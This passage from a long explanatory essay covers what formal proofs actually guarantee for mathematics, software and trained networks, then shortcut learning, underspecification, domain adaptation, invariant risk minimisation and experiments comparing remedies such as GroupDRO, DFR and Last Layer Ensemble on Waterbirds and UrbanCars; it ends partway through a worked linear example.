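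The guarantee covers only the statement that Lean has checked. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also claims more than Lean checked. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted the central theorem, which supplies one counterexample, while the papers also assert that there are infinitely many.

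A formal statement can also differ from the one its author meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to most readers. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass, so the mistake would be discovered. Definitions can be much harder to inspect. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The author thinks the successful proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

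Checking a proof can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it, then succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. The checker may also have a bug, such as the one in Lean that its developers described in August 2026.

### Checking programs

The same approach works for software, where formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. The researchers turned the tests into statements about all inputs, and the language model Claude wrote the proofs. Rocq,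 a proof checker like Lean, then checked them.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) establish that the test programs finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Testing could not cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, but the work took only a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs along the way.

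EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that the result applies only to 239 particular ways of running the libraries, and to mathematical models of the processor and the Linux operating system. It does not rule out other bugs, such as a function that returns the wrong number without crashing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of talking about "formally verified software".

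*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code that has been proven to do exactly what its specification requires for every input. A specification is a precise description of what a program should do, and experts worked on seL4's for years.

Errors can remain in the specification, and AI systems now write many specifications as well as proofs. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a program had to translate into Lean the deliberately false school-algebra claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The program declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics. Lean could process 89.5% of its statements, but only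 60.5% kept the original meaning.

People also make mistakes when they write specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of programming problems with formal specifications. They judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted each of these findings.

### Proving properties of a trained network

After training, a neural network's adjustable numbers are fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function and people can prove things about it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the network for their two spheres makes no errors if all 500 of its numbers are in the correct range. Most networks have no such simple test, so a verifier has to work out which outputs are possible over a whole range of inputs.

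A network with one input x and two internal units illustrates the method. The units compute u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, x − 0.5), and the output is y = u − v + 0.1. The aim is to prove that y is positive for all of the infinitely many values of x from −1 to 1.

| Range of x | Range of u | Range of v | Range that must contain y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| −1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
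| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The first row does not prove the claim, because it combines the lowest u with the highest v, which never occur for the same x. Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem, since y is at least 0.1 in both halves. In a larger network, each unit may need its own split, so the number of pieces can double with every unit.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 internal units. More recent verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that no small change to one particular picture alters the network's answer.

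For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value allow about 10^3,780 versions. No test could check them all, but a proof covers every one. Even so, they make up only about one in 10^3,618 of all possible pictures of that size. The proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake on every nearby picture.

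To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, someone would have to state, in terms of pixel values, exactly which pictures contain a pedestrian. Anyone who could do that could use the statement as the program instead of training a network. The drone networks were easier to specify because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write conditions such as "the other aircraft is far away and much slower". Keles makes a similar point by comparing software to a car, in which the engine has a clear technical function but no formula determines whether a seat is right.

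Engineers can avoid part of the problem by using a simulator that draws a pedestrian at every position within some range. A proof can then cover all the drawings, but whether it holds on the road depends on how closely they match what the camera records. Somebody also has to decide whether a statue, a person on a poster or a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Developers mostly convey what they mean by "pedestrian" through labelled photographs instead of an explicit definition, and many different rules can fit those photographs equally well. Some camera images also contain too little information to determine whether a pedestrian is present.

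## Whether training data can single out the intended rule

Developers who train a system to recognise pedestrians from labelled photographs face two problems. The first, underdetermination, arises when a shortcut fits all the photographs as well as the intended rule does. The second, preference, arises when the photographs include cases that the shortcut gets wrong, but the system relies on it anyway. More photographs of the same kind cannot resolve underdetermination, but they can sometimes change which rule the system relies on.

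### Rules that agree on all the training data

Suppose that two rules, f and g, give the same answer to every input that the training distribution D can produce. A sample from D then looks the same whichever rule is the intended one, however large the sample is, so the learner behaves the same way in both cases. In use, f and g disagree on some share q of inputs. If there are only two possible answers, whatever the learner answers on those inputs is wrong under one of the rules, so

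(error if f is intended) + (error if g is intended) ≥ q

In the star-and-moon experiment, shape and location disagree about half the time once the objects can appear anywhere. Every learner trained on the original images therefore has an error rate of at least 25% when judged by at least one of the two rules. The convolutional network had no errors because the designers meant shape. If they had meant location, it would have been wrong about half the time. Goodman's "green" and "grue" are another pair of rules that fit the same observations but disagree on new cases.

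*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many rules that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples is the standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, the number of cases grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so the early counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Three epidemics with the same early growth can end very differently:

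| β | D | Early growth rate (β − 1/D) | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 20 days | 0.2 | 99% |

More early counts would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. A different kind of data, measurements of how long patients stay infectious, would settle the matter.

A neural network's random starting values alone can determine which of several equally good rules it learns. Developers can check for this underspecification by training the same network several times from different starting values. If the networks have the same held-out score but disagree on some new kind of input, the data did not determine the answer there. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

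When a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended features can, the training distribution favours the wrong rule, and more data from that distribution will only make the learner more confident in it. This differs from underspecification, where the training distribution does not favour one rule over the other.

### Unlabelled data from the new conditions

Developers often have some examples from the conditions in which they will use the system, but without the right answers. Learning from these together with labelled examples from elsewhere is known as domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make it work:

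- Covariate shift: any given input has the same answer (or the same probabilities of each answer) in both places.
- Similar inputs: wherever two candidate rules in H disagree, the inputs involved are about equally common in both places.
- A shared rule: some single rule in H has a low error rate in both places.

The last two are enough together. For every rule in H,

error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + d + λ

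where d measures how different the inputs are, and λ is the lowest total error, adding both places together, that any one rule in H achieves. If a rule has an error rate of 1% in the old place, d is 2% and λ is 1%, then its error rate in the new place is at most 4%. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled examples, but λ depends on the missing answers, so they have to assume that it is small.

Covariate shift, which much of the research assumes, cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. Suppose there are 1,000 numbered points along a line, and each rule in H answers 1 up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it. The labelled examples are all odd-numbered points with the answer 0, and the new inputs are all even-numbered. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the two sets of inputs are similar. Covariate shift holds trivially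 because no point appears in both sets. But the even-numbered points could all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1, and the learner would see the same data in either case. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

A popular technique, reweighting, gives more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can help or do harm, and that it is impossible to tell which from the data. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1. The training answers are 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again, and the new inputs all lie above 0.9. The best single cut-off for the training data predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong for every new input if the answers there are still 1. Reweighting moves the cut-off and gets them all right. But if the answers above 0.9 have changed to 0, reweighting gets every new input wrong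 and the original cut-off gets them all right.

Other methods train a network to describe inputs in a way that hides which place they came from. This can reduce d, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that making inputs look alike does not create labels for a region where the training data had none. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new place.

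### Data from several environments

Developers have more evidence about which rule is intended if they know where each training example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which might stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. Green ground predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, and that variation is a sign that the link may fail elsewhere. Developers usually shuffle all the data together, which loses this information. The creators of MNIST, for instance, mixed digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

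Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a description of the input with the property that one and the same classifier, applied to that description, is the best possible in every environment. Among the descriptions with this property, it picks the one that gives the lowest error. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three quantities:

X₁ = random noise with variance s

Y = X₁ + random noise with variance s

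X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, and s is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from both quantities is about 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both, so this is the invariant rule. If someone later sets X₂ to a million, the rules that use X₂ will be wrong by more than 900,000, but the invariant rule will be unaffected.

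Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot find the environments by itself in shuffled data. They describe two ways of producing coloured digits with a label of 0 or 1. In one, the digit's shape has a stable link to the label, and in the other, its colour does. The table gives the share of digits for which each feature agrees with the label.

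| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable: shape agrees | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is stable: colour agrees | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is stable: shape agrees | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is stable: colour agrees | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical whether shape or colour is the stable feature. In both cases, for example, shape and colour both agree with the label 63.75% of the time. A method that tries to infer the environments from the pooled data therefore has to favour one of the two possibilities. When Lin and colleagues tested one such method after reversing the unstable link, it scored 67.2% with shape as the stable feature and 17.8% with colour. IRM, which received the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Their theorem extends the example to any pooled data in which the unstable features are linked to the label. They suggest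 using other information that often accompanies the data, such as the time or place of each observation.

Knowing the environments is not enough if there are too few of them. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features have a fixed link to the label and dₑ others are unstable, meaning their link varies by environment. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, it relies on unstable features even if it has infinitely many examples from each environment. This happens because each environment imposes only one condition, so with enough unstable features, some combination of them looks equally reliable in every environment. A developer facing ten unstable features would need eleven environments, but nobody knows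 how many such features a photograph has.

The guarantee no longer holds if the input can be a non-linear mixture. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that is almost identical to the invariant one in all the training environments and nearly optimal by IRM's standard. In environments that differ enough from these, it behaves like a rule learned by ordinary training on the pooled data, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable links are reversed. IRM therefore fails in the non-linear case unless the training environments roughly cover the conditions of use.

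The practical algorithm can also fail because it replaces the exact requirement with an approximation that is easier to compute. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with two yes-or-no features where two environments are enough to identify the invariant rule, but the approximate version can still miss it.

### A shortcut that is wrong one time in twenty

A learner can also rely on a shortcut when the training data do single out the intended rule. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a task with two features to show how. In the version below, the label y is +1 or −1, and the features are

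x₁ = y

x₂ = 3y with probability 0.95, and −3y with probability 0.05

The intended feature x₁ always equals the label y, so a rule that uses it alone makes no mistakes. The shortcut x₂ is wrong 5% of the time. The learner computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. Logistic regression, one of the most common training methods, adjusts the two weights to lower the average of ln(1 + e^(−y × score)).

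If both weights start at zero, every example initially has the same influence. The first step then moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label:

w₁: average of y × x₁ = 1

w₂: average of y × x₂ = 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7

The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2.7. An answer is right when y × score is positive. Here, y × score is 1 + 2.7 × 3 = 9.1 where the shortcut agrees with the label, and 1 − 2.7 × 3 = −7.1 where it does not. The learner gets all the exceptions wrong, so its training accuracy is 95%. On data where the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, its accuracy drops to 50%.

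Here the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and is just as simple as the shortcut, but the learner favours the shortcut because it is larger. If x₂ had size 1 instead of 3, the weights would be in the ratio 1 to 0.9, and the learner would get the exceptions right after a single step. Most explanations of shortcut learning do not cover this case. Some assume that the intended feature is an imperfect guide to the label, and others rely on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complicated ones.

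Further training corrects the mistake. Once the shortcut gives the right answer for most examples, those examples have little influence on the next step, and the exceptions have more. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner needs more than 200 steps to get the exceptions right. The weight on the shortcut eventually settles near 0.49, while the weight on the intended feature keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps.

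In the long run, training approaches the largest-margin solution, the rule whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The examples occupy only four points: (1, 3) and (1, −3) for the label +1, and (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) for the label −1. The vertical boundary x₁ = 0 is 1 unit from all four, and tilting it brings it closer to two of them. The largest-margin solution therefore gives the shortcut no weight. The number of examples at each point does not affect this solution, so a single exception would be enough to produce it. With no exceptions, the largest-margin weights would be in the ratio 1 to 3, and the learner would depend mainly on the shortcut.

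### When longer training does not help

Training can approach the largest-margin solution too slowly for that solution to matter. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to that of the intended features, shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. It also shrinks more slowly the more often the shortcut predicts the right label. They confirmed this effect of frequency in neural networks. They started with equal numbers of images in which an added cue agreed and disagreed with the label, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying images cannot change the largest-margin solution, but the networks trained with the copies relied more heavily on the cue.

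In many tasks the largest-margin solution uses the shortcut. Finding the largest margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a linear classifier for handwritten digits needs larger weights the more digits it has to fit. A learner that ignores the shortcut must fit every example using the intended features. A learner that uses it needs those features only for the few examples where the shortcut fails, so its weights are smaller overall.

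Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit everything, in both cases without the shortcut. For a shortcut of size 1 that is independent of the other features once the label is known, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w in the largest-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the score by at least 1.2, which turns a correct answer with a score of 1 into a wrong one. When exceptions are common, r is close to 1, so w cannot be much above zero.

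Random noise in the input can have a similar effect. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same two-feature task, with a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and added 298 random numbers to each example. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on a test in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Its test accuracy was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

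The model had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Adding one exception's noise pattern, which has 298 numbers, to the model's weights moves that exception's score by about 298 units in the right direction, but typically moves any other example's score by only about 17. The model can therefore fix the exceptions one by one with little harm to its other predictions, but the memorised noise is useless on new examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the largest-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough, and there are enough noise features.

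Overparameterised models have more adjustable weights than training examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues which found that these models are especially prone to shortcuts, because they may memorise the examples where the shortcut fails instead of learning the relevant features. But a model can do this without being overparameterised, as the one that Puli and colleagues trained had only 300 weights for its 1,000 examples.

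Puli and colleagues propose training a model to give every example the same score in the direction of its correct label. A rule that uses only a perfect intended feature can do this, but a rule that also uses the shortcut scores the exceptions lower than the rest. In the two-feature example, equal scores require w₁ + 3w₂ = w₁ − 3w₂, so w₂ must be zero. Puli and colleagues prove that the same holds with the noise features if there are more examples than features, and they design loss functions that penalise scores for being too high as well as too low. The proof requires the intended feature to determine the label exactly. If the labels contain mistakes, or the shortcut has no exceptions, equal scores no longer identify the intended rule.

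### Simple features first

In neural networks, simplicity bias can add to these effects. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The network trains on new examples at every step, so it cannot get the exceptions right by memorising them.

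LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Most examples soon have high scores in the right direction and so have little influence on training, leaving the network almost nothing from which to learn the intended rule. If exceptions are rare enough (λ shrinks faster than 1/log d), accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary cases and 0% on the exceptions as d grows, even with enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

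The theorem covers only a limited period of training and exceptions that become vanishingly rare. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learned the intended rule and classified both groups correctly, but it also kept the shortcut in a separate set of units. A simplified calculation for a single unit suggests that the intended feature takes much longer to overtake the shortcut when exceptions are rarer. If the feature starts with a strength of 0.01, this takes about 13 units of time when 10% of cases are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are.

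One repair method retrains only a network's last layer. It relies on the earlier layers having already learned the intended feature, but the network in the theorem has not learned it.

Simplicity and frequency can also produce shortcuts that nobody planned. In *Waterbirds*, a set of bird photographs built to study reliance on backgrounds, most of the training pictures show landbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network without earlier training at first gave the same answer to every picture, so the majority class had become a shortcut alongside the background. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were green, accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation, not visible to people, between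 the label and a difference between two colour channels.

### What more data can change

More data from the same source can help when the shortcut has exceptions. In the task with 298 noise features, a much larger sample would contain more exceptions than the model could fit using noise, so the model would have to use the intended feature. But the number of examples must grow faster than the number of features. Puli and colleagues prove that if both grow in proportion, a model can still rely mainly on the shortcut when its exceptions are rare enough.

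If the shortcut has no exceptions, developers have to create some. Placing 5% of the training stars and moons at random positions would make the location rule wrong on about 2.5% of the images. Shape would then explain the data better than location, although the learner might still rely on location at first. Developers have to suspect that location might matter before they can make this change.

Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, set out conditions under which removal is guaranteed. Their main example is detecting an eye disease in photographs of the retina, where the type of camera and the patient's sex could both serve as shortcuts. The guarantee requires the following:

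- The training data record every shortcut that matters. They may also record irrelevant facts, because statistical tests can identify which ones to correct for.
- Every combination of diagnosis and shortcut value occurs in the data.
- The diagnosis and the shortcuts both affect the photograph but do not cause each other, and the photograph fully preserves the features through which the disease shows.

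Developers can then give each example the weight P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where v is the value of the shortcut. This makes the label and the shortcut independent in the weighted data. In the two-feature example, the weights are 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, for the ordinary cases and 0.25/0.025 = 10 for the exceptions. The weighted average of y × x₂ is then zero, so the first training step puts no weight on the shortcut.

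The guarantee applies to the best possible rule with unlimited data, but a real network could still memorise a few heavily weighted exceptions. If some combination never occurs in the data, weighting cannot make up for it. The conditions also concern causes, which the training data cannot fully confirm, so developers need outside knowledge about how the photographs were produced.

### Whether there is one intended rule

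In the theory, the intended rule exists before training, but researchers define it in different ways. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes several definitions of a shortcut, including one based on non-causal links to the label and one based on sensitivity to small changes in the input. It argues that a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature, and that shortcuts are detected by examining cases where the two features conflict.

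*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer, beyond what the core features contain, in training but not in use. The same feature can therefore be spurious in one hospital and legitimate in another. The definition does not count x₂ as spurious in the two-feature example, because x₁ already equals the label and x₂ adds no information even in training. Yet a learner can still depend on x₂ and fail when it changes.

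The choice of rule also depends on which changes the developers expect. In the example with X₁, X₂ and Y, the invariant rule, which ignores X₂, has a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment, while the best rule using both quantities has an error of about 0.91. Ignoring X₂ makes the predictions much worse for no benefit if nobody interferes with X₂ and conditions stay the same, but it is the only safe choice if X₂ might change without limit. Developers cannot determine from that environment's data which of these futures to prepare for.

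Sometimes the developers have not decided what they intend, for instance how the system should treat a person shown on a poster. A learned system will still give an answer, and there is no basis for calling it an error until the developers decide.

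## Experiments that try to remove shortcuts

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the rule a network should learn and know which cue competes with it, often because they added the cue themselves. They can then change only that cue and count how many of the network's answers change. These experiments have almost eliminated networks' reliance on particular cues. But most of the best methods need someone to identify the cue first, and removing one cue can increase the errors caused by another.

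### Predictive cues and easy cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a cue's predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

The researchers created artificial data with an intended feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They spread each feature, a single number, over 100 input values in a fixed pattern. Multiplying a feature by a constant made it more available without adding information. The best possible classifier for such data may use the shortcut a little, so they counted only reliance beyond that as bias.

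When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less accurate than the intended feature. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of it, although Nagarajan and colleagues had found that a linear learner can also rely more on a larger cue, at least early in training.

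Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that a very wide network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's size and μ rises with its predictivity. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature if that feature is more than about 24% larger. They conclude that some bias towards available features is inevitable in such networks, but the rule gives only the direction of the bias, which could be small.

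They also trained image networks on *Waterbirds*, whose creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. They kept the bird 99% reliable as a guide to the label and made the background gradually more reliable. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these birds was higher when they enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour. Making a cue harder to use can therefore weaken a shortcut even if the cue stays just as predictive, but the researchers had to know that the background was the cue to make these changes.

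### The main remedies

In the standard version of *Waterbirds*, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the network does worst. There are five main ways of raising it:

- Rebalancing and reweighting give the rare groups more influence. GroupDRO keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the largest errors, so it needs to know the background of every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, then gives more weight to the images that network got wrong, on the assumption that these are where the shortcut fails.
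- Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits the final layer on data with equal numbers from each group.
- Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as the same bird in front of a different scene.
- Counterfactual inputs are versions of one input that differ only in the cue. Developers can train a system on them or combine a finished system's answers to them.
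- A penalty adds to the loss whenever the network's answer changes with the cue.

Ali Alavi compared several of these methods in *Peel, Don't Whack*. All used the same network, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Alavi's own method, PEEL, puts the training birds on random backgrounds and adds a penalty.

| Method | What it needs to know about the background | Worst-group accuracy |
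|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.1% |
| JTT | Group labels for choosing settings | 80.6% |
| GroupDRO | Group labels for the training images | 86.3% |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set | 92.2% |
| PEEL | An exact way to swap backgrounds | 94.0% |

DFR removed about 70% of the errors in the worst group, and PEEL removed about 77%. The remaining errors are not necessarily due to the background, because some birds are hard to identify in any setting.

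### How much influence remains

Alavi measured the remaining influence more directly with pictures of cats and dogs. Each picture had four planted cues (a corner patch, a tint, a border and faint stripes), and each cue matched the animal 95% of the time. A network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 99.2% of new pictures from the same source, but its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training on pictures with all four cues randomised raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Without the cues, the animals in this experiment can be classified with only about 73% accuracy, so hardly any of the remaining error came from the cues.

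The randomised cues still had a small effect on the network's score, averaging 0.10 on a scale of how strongly a cue affects it, compared with 5.27 for cues left in place. Accuracy fell under the old conditions, where, as under the new ones, a network that ignores the cues cannot do much better than 73%.

Retraining only the last layer on the edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, because the earlier layers had never learned features of the animals. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes a similar failure. In a similar experiment with bird photographs and a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer gave 95.7%, compared with 98.2% from retraining the whole network.

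### Specialised methods and ordinary training

The *Waterbirds* training data include every combination of bird and background, and several of the methods receive labels for these combinations. Preparing a system for conditions absent from the training data is harder. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for this. It has seven image collections, each divided into domains. In one collection, for example, the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 networks for their first version, which compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including GroupDRO and invariant risk minimisation.

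Ordinary training, with a modern network and augmentation, beat the best earlier results on four of the collections by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The final version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper covered 14 algorithms, and none beat ordinary training by more than one point. On *Waterbirds*, however, GroupDRO gained 12 points in Alavi's comparison, probably because it was given the cue to correct for and examples of every group.

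Some of the earlier advantage of specialised methods may have come from the choice of settings, such as how fast a network learns. Developers have no data from the hidden domain, so they must guess which settings will work there. Some earlier papers did not explain how researchers chose the settings, so the choice may have relied on the test data.

Ordinary training has since improved further. *ERM++* (2023) reports that using the training data better, and selecting and regularising the network's weights more carefully, gave a gain of more than 5% on five collections and beat the best specialised methods of the time. It is less clear why ordinary training does so well. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that the domain adaptation theory of Ben-David and colleagues does not closely account for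 it.

DomainBed doesn't measure whether a method has removed a particular shortcut, because in most of its datasets the images look different across domains but the link between image and label stays the same.

### Two shortcuts at once

*Waterbirds* was designed to test reliance on one shortcut, the background. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when there are two shortcut cues. The title refers to an arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

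Each image in the UrbanCars collection shows a car and a smaller object pasted onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background might be an alley or a forest road, and the object a fire hydrant or a cow. In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently. Both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

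The table gives accuracy under the training conditions, then the change in percentage points when one or both cues fail to match the car.

| Method | Accuracy in training conditions | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO, labels for both cues | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
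| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Domain Independent, labels for both cues | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| EIIL, groups inferred after one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, groups inferred after two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Domain Independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each combination of cues, removed nearly all reliance on the two cues when it had labels for both, but it lost 8.6 points of accuracy under the training conditions. When Li and colleagues supplied labels for only one cue, all four label-based methods they tried became more dependent on the other. For example, GroupDRO with background labels reduced the accuracy lost to a wrong background to about 4 points but more than doubled the accuracy lost to a wrong object.

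EIIL tries to infer the groups from an early version of the network instead of using labels. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL therefore corrected mainly for the background when it used the one-pass network and mainly for the object when it used the two-pass network, and each time it made the other shortcut worse.

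Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains one final layer on images with swapped backgrounds, another on images with swapped objects and a third on unaltered images. A further component estimates which type a new image resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly. The method needs no group labels, but its users have to know both kinds of cue and how to alter them. Li and colleagues leave unknown kinds of shortcut to future work.

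### Why removing one cue can expose another

Despite its side effects, GroupDRO with labels for only the background raised accuracy on the worst case, cars with both cues wrong, from 29.3% to 39.5%. Accuracy on those cars rose in every UrbanCars experiment in which a method had labels for just one cue.

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains this with a simplified linear model, in which the intended feature and the cues each add to or subtract from a total, and a positive total gives the right answer. Suppose the car, which is the intended feature, has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5.

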